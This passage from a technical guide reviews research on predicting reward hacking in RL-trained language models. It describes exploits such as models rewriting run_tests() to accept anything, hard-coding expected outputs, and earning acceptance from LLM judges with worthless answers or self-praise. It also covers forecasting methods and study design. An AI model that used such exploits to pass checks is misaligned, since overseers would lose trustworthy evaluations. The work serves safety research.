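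Tests of component skills can also miss a skill that a model has. Some models that had learned the second operation only from 300 combined examples failed nearly every isolated test of it, yet RL raised their success on combined problems from under 1 percent to between 17 and 40 percent. Qu doesn't claim that testing components improves on counting complete solutions.

### From correct answers to harmful behavior

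None of these experiments measured harmful behavior, so applying their results to it is an inference. If a developer counts misbehavior as the "success", pass@k is the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ responses misbehaves. A high value is a warning if the reward favors the misbehavior.

By the same reasoning, a model's average loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to how readily it writes working cheats. Questions about whether it can read a test file, or knows what special-casing is, measure component skills, and its answers don't reliably show whether it can or does combine those skills into a cheat.

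Two base models with the same average rate of misbehavior can pose different risks. For example, a "diffuse" model might misbehave 1 percent of the time on every prompt, while a "concentrated" one might always misbehave on 1 percent of prompts and never on the others.

| | Diffuse | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1% | 1% |
| Prompts with at least one case in 100 samples | 63% | 1% |
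| Groups of eight that mix good and bad behavior | 7.7% | 0% |
| Average rate if RL multiplies the odds by 148 on every prompt | 60% | 1% |
| Average rate if the bad prompts grow to 20% of use | 1% | 20% |

The developer of the diffuse model should worry most about RL with many rollouts and a reward that misbehavior can earn. Any prompt might then produce a cheat, alongside honest attempts that score worse. (The multiplier of 148 is the one for a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.2.)

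For the concentrated model, the larger danger is a change in prompts. Light SFT may also leave its misbehavior in place if no training example resembles the prompts that trigger it. Even an RL reward that penalizes the misbehavior may not remove it, because the model misbehaves in every response to those prompts and GRPO has no good response to reinforce.

The developer can tell the two models apart without drawing 100 samples per prompt. With ten samples on each of 1,000 prompts, both models would misbehave about 100 times, but the diffuse model's cases would fall on about 96 different prompts and the concentrated model's on ten. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to extrapolate from such counts by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates of individual prompts and calculating pass@k from it.

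The choice of $k$ should match the training recipe. A run that makes three passes over its prompts, with 64 samples per prompt in each pass, draws 192 samples per prompt, so pass@10 would miss much of what the run will sample. The prompts and sampling temperature should also match those used in training, as Gemma's six solved prompts show. Whether training amplifies what it samples still depends on the reward.

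### Multiplying a behavior's rate by its chance of reward

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the closest test of this idea on reward hacking, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a language model as judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before RL, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates and the number of responses per training step (256) to get the pattern's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded cases per step.

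For example, a pattern that appears in 4 percent of the model's responses and that the judge accepts 61 percent of the time has an exposure of 6.2. A pattern that appears in only 0.3 percent of responses has an exposure of 0.7, even though the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 of those runs, and the model's own rate alone in only 2. In six further runs, the team seeded just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the two rates ranked them differently. Exposure again identified the right pattern every time, and the team had recorded its predictions before training.

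A base-model metric resembles the measure that did worst here, which was the model's own rate with no information about the reward. The reward also matters because an accepted exploit has a larger advantage when the judge accepts few ordinary answers, as it did on the hard problems where all the exploitation occurred.

Exposure predicted only which exploit came first. In several runs, that exploit later gave way to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. The patterns were naturally too rare to study, with only 19 cases across all patterns in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added them to the SFT data. The unmodified model never exploited the judge within 300 steps. These runs support measuring the checkpoint that enters RL, together with its reward, but they don't test whether natural differences between base models predict anything.

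### Estimating rates too low to count

Ordinary sampling takes many responses to detect a rare behavior. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five assistants. When each model gave only its most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent. Phi-4 went from 1.0 percent on the first test to only 27 percent on the second, so models that look nearly alike on a standard test can differ greatly in their rare behavior.

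Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples they needed by using importance sampling, which draws responses from a modified model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the modification. If $p$ is the original model and $q$ the modified one, each harmful response $y$ counts as $p(y)/q(y)$ instead of 1. Suppose the original model cheats in 1 of every 10,000 responses and the modified model in 1 of every 10. A hundred samples from the modified model would contain about ten cheating responses, and if each counts as 0.001, the estimate is 10 × 0.001/100, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

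*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a related problem, using tests on a few hundred queries to forecast the worst result among tens of thousands. Both methods estimate the risk from a model as it is now, without predicting how training will change it.

In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried importance sampling on exploits that a model was still learning. The group fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on some kinds of coding exploit and tested it on others. To find likely exploits, it trained a second copy of the model to exploit tests, had that copy write out its reasoning, and gave the opening words to the original model to continue. The table compares the estimates with the rates found by ordinary sampling.

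| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

Early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The first implied three exploits per billion attempts, when the real number was about 290,000. One later estimate was above 100 percent, which can happen when a few samples carry very large weights.

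The method missed the most common way the model exploited tests. At checkpoint 15, 62 percent of the successful exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and the model seemed to have stumbled on them. The second copy's reasoning was from the start about exploiting the test, so the estimate mostly covered deliberate exploits. A base-model metric that measures whether an assistant would choose to cheat could also miss exploits that a model finds by accident.

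How fast the early estimates rose was more useful than how high they were. Using only that trend, EleutherAI predicted which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10 percent. With the first two checkpoints, the AUC was 0.90, meaning a kind that later exceeded that rate ranked above one that didn't 90 percent of the time. With a third checkpoint, the AUC was 1.00. The probability the model assigned to ready-made examples of exploits predicted no better than chance, which is a reason to doubt that a tournament like the one Chen and colleagues propose would work on a fixed set of written cheats.

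These predictions covered only 16 cases, 6 positive and 10 negative. The training was SFT, not RL, and most of the negative cases came from models trained on ordinary data, so the task was mostly to distinguish models that were learning to exploit tests from models that weren't. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is much easier than predicting the result of a real RL run. Measuring a trend also requires several checkpoints from the training itself, whereas a base-model metric gives a single value before that training starts.

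### A warning sign that appears during RL

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, also looked for early signs of reward hacking, this time in real RL runs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with tests that it could cheat in three ways. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might exploit the tests. The score is the share of solutions for which other models judged that all three answers showed clear understanding.

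The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained 25 percent of responses. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. Twenty steps later, checkpoints with high scores and hacking rates below 5 percent were hacking 37 percent of the time, while those with low scores and hacking rates of 15 to 30 percent were hacking only 25 percent of the time.

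In another run, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with sound ones partway through. Hacking fell from 40 percent to 3 percent, but the score stayed near 0.73. When they brought the flawed tests back, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who looked only at the low hacking rate would have missed how quickly the model could return to hacking.

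Beigi and colleagues measured this score on RL checkpoints, not base models, and only for three exploits they already knew about. What it detects seems to develop largely during RL, since an honest model scored only about 0.15. Base models might all score about that low before RL, however they behave later, and the researchers didn't test whether differences at that stage predict anything. Developers who know which exploits to ask about can use the score on a pilot run of the recipe they plan to use.

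## Use a few reference runs to predict an untried recipe

Piloting every recipe takes a lot of compute when a developer has dozens of prompt orders, group sizes and learning rates to choose from. To reduce that compute, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) proposes running one recipe a few times on a small model, learning from those runs how hacking spreads between prompts, and then simulating the other recipes. The forecast depends on both the starting model and the recipe, whereas a metric measured on the starting model has the same value for every recipe.

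### When hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues, who worked at Google Research and the University of Illinois, ask when reward hacking will become dominant under a planned recipe, using no data from a run of that recipe. If $H_t$ is the share of rollouts that hack at training step $t$, the onset is

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}.$$

Repeated runs of one recipe reach this point at different steps, so the goal is to predict the distribution of onsets. A run that never reaches 50 percent gets its last step as its onset. Hacking can also be frequent before the onset, since a run with hacking in 49 percent of rollouts is still below the threshold.

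Most of the experiments use 992 programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt names a function, `run_tests()`, that will evaluate the solution but doesn't show its code, so the model can write its own version that accepts anything. The model gets 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more if the code passes either the real tests or the model's own. A detector labels each response as correct, hacking or other. Working code with a rigged `run_tests()` counts as hacking.

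Prime Intellect found that the more common a word was before RL, the sooner it took over. In the coding experiments, however, a model that hacked more before RL could take much longer to reach onset. The recipe also made a large difference for the same starting model. Putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few honest attempts succeed and hacks have little competition. Raising the number of rollouts per prompt also brought onset forward, while lowering the learning rate delayed it, apparently beyond the end of most runs.

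The rollout result is compatible with the finding by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues that larger groups made a rare behavior less likely to take off. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of rollouts fixed, while Deng and colleagues kept the number of prompts per step fixed at 16. If one attempt in 200 is a successful hack, a group of 16 contains at least one 7.7 percent of the time, and a group of 64 does so 27.4 percent of the time. With 16 prompts per step, that averages 1.2 such groups per step at the smaller size and 4.4 at the larger, so hacking should spread faster per step with larger groups. But the larger groups use four times as many rollouts to get 3.6 times as many groups with a successful hack, so they produce slightly fewer such groups per rollout.

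### One step of the simulation

SimHack doesn't simulate the network's weights. It tracks only how likely each prompt is to produce each of the three kinds of response:

1. Sample the starting model many times on every training prompt, and record the shares of correct, hacking and other responses.
2. Take the prompts that the recipe would use next, and draw the planned number of responses at random from their current shares.
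3. Calculate each response's advantage within its group, as GRPO does.
4. Update the shares for every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the planned run.

Running this 100 times with different random draws gives a distribution of onsets. The fourth step relies on what the reference runs have taught the simulator. For each prompt, let $\Delta_t$ be how far RL has moved the log-ratio of hacking to "other" responses from its starting value, with a second such number for correct responses. The update, leaving out a term that smooths it over several steps, is

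$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\left(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t\right),$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. The additive term $b_t$ moves a prompt's log-ratio directly, and the multiplicative term $A_t$ speeds up or reverses the movement so far. Both depend on the responses in the batch.

In an invented example, the batch for one update contains only prompt P, with 16 responses: four correct, four hacking and eight failures. Correct and hacking responses get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and each rewarded response has an advantage of +1. Averaged over all 16 responses, hacking and correct solutions each contribute a signal of 4/16, or 0.25.

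The step can also change hacking on prompt Q, which isn't in the batch. Q started with 2 percent hacking, 18 percent correct and 80 percent other, and earlier steps have raised its hacking log-ratio by 1.0, which puts hacking at 5.3 percent. If the reference runs showed that hacking on P raises Q's hacking log-ratio by 0.8 per unit of signal and that correct answers on P lower it by 0.2, then $b_t$ is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. If $A_t$ is 0.05 and $\eta_t$ is 1, the log-ratio rises by 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.15 = 0.20, which brings hacking on Q to 6.3 percent.

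Deng and colleagues learn these effects by feeding the simulator the actual responses from each step of the reference runs and adjusting it until its predicted shares fit the observed ones. With 992 prompts and two behaviors, there are nearly four million possible effects of one prompt-behavior pair on another, far too many to estimate separately. They therefore give each prompt a few short lists of numbers that describe how strongly it influences other prompts and how strongly it responds to them.

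### Why hacking spreads between prompts

Prompts affect one another because they share the network's weights. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known equation for how this changes the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. When training follows the exact gradient of expected reward over $N$ prompts,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'}\mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\left[r(x',y'),\,K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\right].$$

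Here $K$ measures how much an update that makes $y'$ more likely on prompt $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely on prompt $x$. Training on $x'$ makes similar shortcuts more likely on other prompts if a shortcut earns reward on $x'$, and less likely if the checker rejects it. SimHack's learned effects are a rough estimate of these influences between prompts.

Li and colleagues tested this on 64 multiplication problems, using a transformer small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before RL, wrong answers made up about 13 percent of accepted responses. RL reduced that share to 2.5 percent when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share after RL averaged 16 percent, with individual runs ranging from 2 to 56 percent. When each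 problem had its own parameters, using the same wrong answer for every problem made almost no difference.

The learning rate could change the direction of the effect. At three times the learning rate, the share of the universally accepted wrong answer rose by an average of 60 points. A developer who only counts the prompts where a shortcut works therefore can't tell whether RL will amplify it.

Something similar may have happened in SimHack's second environment, where the model is prompted for the shortest code that passes the examples shown. Before RL, wrong algorithms that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and solutions that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. This may be because hard-coding works wherever the examples are visible, while a wrong algorithm that passes the examples for one problem might fail them for the next.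 Deng and colleagues don't test this explanation, but whatever the cause, a metric that only compared the two starting rates would have predicted the wrong shortcut.

### Forecasts for eight recipes

The dataset contains 325 RL runs under 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million rollouts. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of one recipe on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter version and ran each recipe ten times.

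For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the median onset of the other five, repeating this with 100 different splits. The table gives the error in the predicted median, in percent.

| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompt order, first version | 13.3 | 16.9 |
| Random prompt order, second version | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9 | 27.4 |
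| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1 | 44.5 |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 19.3 | 40.3 |
| 64 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 11.3 | 23.5 |

A simulation can forecast onset better than five real runs of the same recipe because five runs are a small sample. Suppose the typical onset is step 80 in one half of the ten runs and step 100 in the other. Using either half to predict the other gives an error of 20 steps, while a forecast of 90 is off by only 10 for both. So even a perfect forecast of the middle of all ten runs would still have an error of about 12 percent, roughly half that of the five-run forecast, and SimHack did about that well.

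The recipe with the lower learning rate made the test easier. Both methods had exactly zero error on it, almost certainly because those runs mostly ended before onset, so the last step was counted as the onset for both real and simulated runs. Without this recipe, SimHack would still be clearly ahead, with an average error of 12.9 percent compared with 26.9 percent for the five real runs. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets would fall from 0.85 to about 0.78 for SimHack and from 0.67 to about 0.50 for the five real runs, because this recipe was easy to place last.

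A developer deciding how long to train may care more about early onsets than typical ones, so Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would reach onset. They gave forecasts that were too late four times the penalty of forecasts that were too early. On this measure, SimHack's loss was 7.9 percent, hardly better than the 8.3 percent from five real runs, and it did worse than the real runs on three of the eight recipes.

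The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. But the developer also has to measure the starting model. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of the 992 prompts, about a million in total, or roughly as many as twenty average runs of the larger model would generate at the default settings. They don't say how many GPU-hours this took. The measurement needs no training and can be reused for every recipe, so the method should save compute when there are many recipes to compare.

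All eight forecasts start from the same 4-billion-parameter model, so the test doesn't show whether SimHack can rank different starting models of the same size under one recipe. A developer choosing between two base models needs that ranking.

### Looking for a safer prompt order

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose a prompt order. They simulated a set of orders, including some designed by hand to delay hacking, and picked four hand-designed ones with promising forecasts. In real runs, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average with these than with four ordinary orders. Before onset, the rate of correct solutions without hacking was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

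This is a large improvement for a change that requires no new data, but the simulator may not account for all of it. Deng and colleagues didn't report real runs of hand-designed orders that SimHack had ranked poorly, so the four orders might have done well without screening. A later onset also helps only if the developer stops training in time.

The learned effects can also show which prompts are most likely to spread hacking to other prompts. The sample responses from the three highest-ranked prompts include hard-coded outputs and code that ignores most of the problem. Deng and colleagues don't report how much removing these prompts would delay the onset of hacking. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of what to remove matters, since two corrections to their checker that removed equally many errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart. They recommend first fixing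 the mistakes the model already makes across many prompts.

### What SimHack assumes stays the same

SimHack measures the starting shares for each new model and takes the prompt order, number of rollouts and learning rate from the planned recipe. It assumes that the effects between prompts stay the same, so a selection diagram would have no square on those effects. The main test supports this assumption across a roughly sevenfold difference in model size and several recipe changes, but it used the same reward, loophole and pool of prompts throughout.

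Deng and colleagues ran some training with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 instead of the usual 0.001, but they don't report testing whether forecasts made from one value hold at the other. The simulator has no input for β. Its multiplicative term could learn to pull a prompt back toward its starting shares, as a KL penalty does, but only as strongly as in the reference runs. A developer who plans to change β should therefore include reference runs at the new value. Comparing 0.001 with 0.01 may not reveal much, because the two values may be too close. A successful hack earns 3 points more than code that merely compiles, so by the tilt formula, hacking can become almost universal under either penalty on problems the model can't solve honestly.

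New prompts also require new reference runs, because the simulator hasn't learned those prompts' effects. For the second loophole, Deng and colleagues describe only a forecast from the smaller model to the larger one with the same prompt order. They don't report using effects learned from one loophole to predict the other.

The count of successful groups that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues proposed is much simpler, since it requires only one number from the starting model. It remained a useful predictor in 910 further runs covering twelve recipe changes. But a developer would still need some runs under a new recipe to find that recipe's takeoff threshold. The count also predicts only whether a behavior will take off, not when.

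Both methods also rely on how often the starting model shows a behavior, which can miss what it has already learned. For example, one checkpoint trained by Beigi and colleagues rarely hacked but quickly resumed hacking once the flawed tests returned. SimHack would presumably give that checkpoint the same forecast as a new model with the same shares. Beigi and colleagues also developed a score for how well a model understands its exploits, which might add the missing information. In their runs, sustained hacking began within about 20 steps at a score of 0.55, but took more than 60 steps at 0.15.

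The evidence is indirect for a developer with a base-model safety metric, because the starting checkpoints were already assistants and the behavior was a known exploit that a program could detect. Nobody has tested whether the same approach can forecast a broad disposition such as deceptiveness, for which there may be no reliable label on each rollout.

### Onset when a language model is the judge

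Onset also varies widely when the reward comes from a language model instead of unit tests. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria, and the answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found a chosen feature in it, such as certain words or self-praise. Because they recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the model began to gain the bonus at the expense of quality.

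They define onset as the point when the gap between the total score and the rubric score and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature are both large enough. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. With a bonus of 0.5, the gap becomes large enough when about 16 to 24 percent of answers earn the bonus, so these onsets come earlier in the spread of a hack than SimHack's.

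| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing phrases | None | |
| Health | A fixed format | None | |

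The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Features with lower odds ratios took longer to spread (rank correlation −0.83 across the six runs that reached onset). Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also promotes features that tend to accompany good answers and works against those that don't.

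That explanation is plausible, but six runs are weak evidence, and the odds ratio isn't available before training. For the earliest onset, at step 68, it would have given a developer only eight steps of warning. The two runs without an onset are another reason to forecast for a whole recipe. With the same bonus for warm closing phrases, the same model reached onset almost immediately on health questions but never did on instruction-following tasks. Wang and colleagues think such phrases were too rare on those tasks for the model to discover the bonus.

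The size of the bonus mattered less consistently. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved onset from step 133 to step 70 for certain words in health answers, and from step 316 to step 262 for the fixed format. Part of this shift probably comes from how onset is defined, since a larger bonus produces the required gap with fewer answers. The step at which 20 percent of answers had the feature fell from 139 to 80 for the words, but only from 171 to 169 for the format.

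The format may have spread slowly partly because the starting model was worse at producing it. Wang and colleagues asked that model, without any RL, to produce each feature. It succeeded at least 95 percent of the time with the words, closing phrases and self-praise, but only 66 percent of the time with the format. In the five other runs that reached onset, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps, while the format spread more gradually. Only one feature was hard to produce, so this could be a coincidence, but the test takes little enough compute to repeat on any starting model.

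## Test the metric across recipes and decide what can be claimed

Nobody has yet published a study that takes the same base models through both SFT and RL and compares their safety, so a developer who wants to rely on a metric has to run at least a small version of that experiment. The closest study so far, Kang and colleagues' work on mathematics scores, used more than a million GPU-hours, but a study of one metric and one kind of misbehavior can be much smaller.

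### Fix the measurements, then cross base models with recipes

Before any training, the developer should write down the metric, the outcome and the rule for judging success. The description of the metric should include the questions, their format and the scoring formula. The description of the outcome should include the tasks, the sampling temperature, the detector that labels special-casing, and the training step at which special-casing is counted. Without this record, the developer can keep trying metrics until one fits. With six base models, an unrelated metric has a 2.9 percent chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.83 or more with the outcome. If the developer tries ten unrelated metrics, the chance that at least one does so is 26 percent.

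*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials of how access to AI affects people, but its p-value threshold for new causal claims is useful here too. The threshold is 0.005, stricter than the usual 0.05. A ranking needs at least six base models to meet it. Five models have 120 possible orders, so chance alone would produce a perfect ranking 0.8 percent of the time. Six models have 720 possible orders, which lowers the probability to 0.14 percent.

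The base models should cover the range of metric values that the developer expects among real candidates. Some should have similar values, because a metric that separates only the extremes won't help the developer choose between similar models. The developer then trains each base model with every recipe.

| Recipe | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| SFT | The light recipe under which the metric probably looked good |
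| SFT and DPO | Adds preferences without new rollouts |
| SFT and RL, strong KL penalty | Keeps rates low enough to compare |
| SFT and RL, weak KL penalty | Resembles many published recipes |
| SFT and RL, no KL penalty | Removes the pull toward the starting model |
| SFT and RL, several times longer | Gives slow behaviors time to take off |
| SFT and RL, different reward | Changes what training favors |

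The KL penalty has to be much stronger than in most published recipes. With a reward gap of 1, a β of one third multiplies the odds of special-casing by 20 at the optimum. With the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, every base model could end up special-casing nearly 100 percent of the time.

Running each combination with three random seeds would take 126 runs for six base models, 90 of them with RL. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 RL runs on models of up to 4 billion parameters, or about 28 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, the 90 RL runs would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, though larger models or long agentic tasks would take far more.

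If compute is short, the developer should first cut repeated seeds, running three seeds for only two of the base models and one seed for the rest. This reduces the 90 RL runs to 50 and still gives an estimate of how much repeated runs differ. Extra base models help more than extra seeds in estimating how outcomes rise with the metric. Suppose base models scatter around the true relation by 0.5 in log-odds and repeated runs of one model scatter by another 0.5. Training twelve base models once each then gives half the error variance of training four base models three times each. The developer should next drop either the weak-penalty or the no-penalty recipe, whichever is less like the product's. The number of base models and the recipe reserved for the final test should be cut last.

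### A line for each recipe

A simple way to summarize the results is to fit a straight line for each recipe on the log-odds scale:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{outcome}) = a_{\text{recipe}} + b_{\text{recipe}} \times \operatorname{logit}(\text{metric}).$$

The intercept $a$ raises or lowers all the base models' odds of misbehaving together, and the slope $b$ measures how much of the difference between the models remains after training. If one model's odds on the metric are three times another's, its odds of misbehaving after training are also three times as high when $b = 1$, but only 1.7 times as high when $b = 0.5$. When $b = 0$, the metric doesn't predict any difference between the models, and when $b$ is negative, it ranks them in reverse order.

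The exponential tilt adds the reward gap divided by β to a behavior's log-odds. If this addition is the same for every base model, and the metric's log-odds differ from the behavior's log-odds at the start of RL only by a constant, then the slope is $b = 1$, and a new reward or a new β changes only $a$. This result is derived from the formula and is not an established finding, and both conditions could easily fail. It also doesn't apply to SFT, where perfect copying of the demonstrations would give $b = 0$.

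The derivation holds for one prompt at a time, and averaging over prompts changes the result. For example, a model might special-case in 1 percent of attempts on half of the prompts and in 50 percent on the other half, for an average of 25.5 percent. If RL multiplies the odds by 20 on every prompt, the two rates become 17 and 95 percent and the average becomes 56 percent, so the odds computed from the average rise only 3.7-fold. Huitfeldt and colleagues list this property, called non-collapsibility, among the known shortcomings of standard effect measures.

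It is therefore better to fit the line to individual responses using a generalized linear mixed model, which gives each prompt, run and base model its own offset. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) planned such an analysis in advance to study whether coding agents follow instructions, with offsets for runs and tasks because results from the same run tend to be alike. The base-model offset matters most here. Without it, the model would count 10,000 responses from six base models as 10,000 independent tests of the metric instead of six.

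*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, recommends considering these models for AI evaluation in general. They often gave more precise estimates than simple averages in tests on 22 language models, but they need more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

### Two RL recipes that look the same after one run

The table shows invented results, in percentages, for four base models. SFT halves the odds of misbehavior for all of them. The first RL recipe multiplies the metric's odds by 20 for every model, while the second multiplies them by 40, 20, 10 and 2, from the top row to the bottom.

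| Metric | After SFT | After the first RL recipe | After the second RL recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 51 | 68 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 69 | 69 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 83 | 71 |
| 40 | 25 | 93 | 57 |

A developer who expected the SFT rates after the first RL recipe would be wrong by 49 to 72 percentage points, but would still choose the best base model. One RL run is enough to correct the levels. If the developer trains the model whose metric is 10 percent and gets a rate of 69 percent, the odds have risen 20-fold, and multiplying the other models' odds by the same factor gives their rates. A real run would be noisier. If it gave 60 percent by chance, the predictions for the other three models would be 42, 77 and 90 percent, which are somewhat too low but in the right order.

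After the second recipe, the model with the worst metric has the best outcome. This could happen if cheating increases reward most for the base models that cheat least. At β = 0.1, reward gaps of 0.37, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.07 would produce these multipliers. A fitted line has a slope of −0.16. Changing the intercept can't correct the ranking, because adding the same number to every model's log-odds leaves their order unchanged.

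The model with a metric of 10 percent ends at 69 percent under both recipes, so a single run on it can't show which one the developer has. Runs on the models with the lowest and highest metrics can, because they end at 51 and 93 percent under the first recipe and at 68 and 57 percent under the second. Two base models from opposite ends of the range, each with a repeat run, are therefore about the smallest useful check under a new recipe.

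The same two models also help to test whether log-odds is the right scale. When a treatment makes an outcome more common, the approach Huitfeldt and colleagues describe often leads to a different assumption, that a constant share of the cases without the outcome stay that way. In the single run above, good behavior fell from 90 to 31 percent, so 34 percent of it remained. Applying that share to the other three models predicts misbehavior rates of 67, 72 and 79 percent, while a constant shift in log-odds predicts 51, 83 and 93 percent. The run on the middle model fits both assumptions equally well.

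Medical statisticians make a similar choice when they move a risk model to a new hospital. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a series of tests for deciding whether to keep the original model, change its intercept, change its intercept and slope, or refit it completely. With only six base models, such tests would often keep a slope of 1 because there is too little data to reject it. A confidence interval for $b$ is more informative. An interval from −0.2 to 1.8, for example, would mean the study has not shown that the metric works.

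### Rates near zero and 100 percent

Very high or very low rates can make a good metric look useless. Suppose RL multiplies the odds by 22,000 for all four models in the table, as the tilt predicts for a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1. Their rates end between 99.91 and 99.99 percent, still in the right order and with a slope of exactly 1. But if the developer tests each model on 500 responses, the expected number of honest responses among all 2,000 is less than one, so the study will probably show a tie or near-tie.

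The same rates can also make a failure hard to see. If the second RL recipe had multiplied every model's odds by a further 1,000, all four would be above 99.9 percent. A forecast of nearly 100 percent for each model would look very accurate, even though the metric still ranked the models wrongly.

Near zero, the problem is too few samples. Finding no special-casing in 300 responses is consistent with a true rate of 1 percent or 0.01 percent, whose odds differ 101-fold. Fitting the line to counts avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it can't recover a difference that the sample was too small to detect.

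The best remedy is to score checkpoints throughout each run and compare the models while their rates lie between, say, 5 and 95 percent. Onset can also be the outcome, provided the analysis treats a run that never reaches it as having an onset after the last step, not at it.

Noise in the metric can also look like a failure. If a quarter of the variation in the metric's measured log-odds is noise, a true slope of 1 will appear as about 0.75. Scoring each base model separately on two halves of the question set shows how large this effect is.

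### Hold out a whole recipe

If a developer fits the lines to a random 80 percent of the runs and tests them on the rest, both parts will contain the same recipes. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) warns that randomly splitting a large set of patients gives a weak test, because the two parts differ only by chance. For data from several hospitals, it describes internal-external cross-validation as more informative. This method fits the model to data from all but one hospital, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital.

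Applied to recipes instead of hospitals, this procedure shows how well the metric performs on each recipe when it is fitted on the others. The final test should use an additional recipe that the developer did not look at while choosing the metric or the analysis. That recipe should differ from the others about as much as the product's recipe will. If the product will be trained with a new reward, for example, a held-out recipe that changes only the prompt order is too easy a test.

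The fitted lines don't provide an intercept for a new recipe, so predicting its level is much harder than predicting its ranking. Suppose the intercepts of six recipes average 1.4, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If intercepts are normally distributed and the slope is 1, a 95 percent prediction interval for a base model with a metric of 10 percent runs from 0.3 to 98.5 percent. More prompts or seeds would barely narrow the interval, because its width comes mostly from real differences between recipes.

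The held-out test should therefore have two parts. The developer first predicts the order of all the base models without any runs under the new recipe. The developer then uses one or two runs to set the intercept and predicts the levels of the remaining models. Debray and colleagues stress that validation should measure how well a prediction model performs rather than give a yes or no. Predictions that are typically off by 3 points and predictions that are typically off by 20 can rank the base models identically but lead to different decisions.

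### Find the tipping point when there are no RL runs

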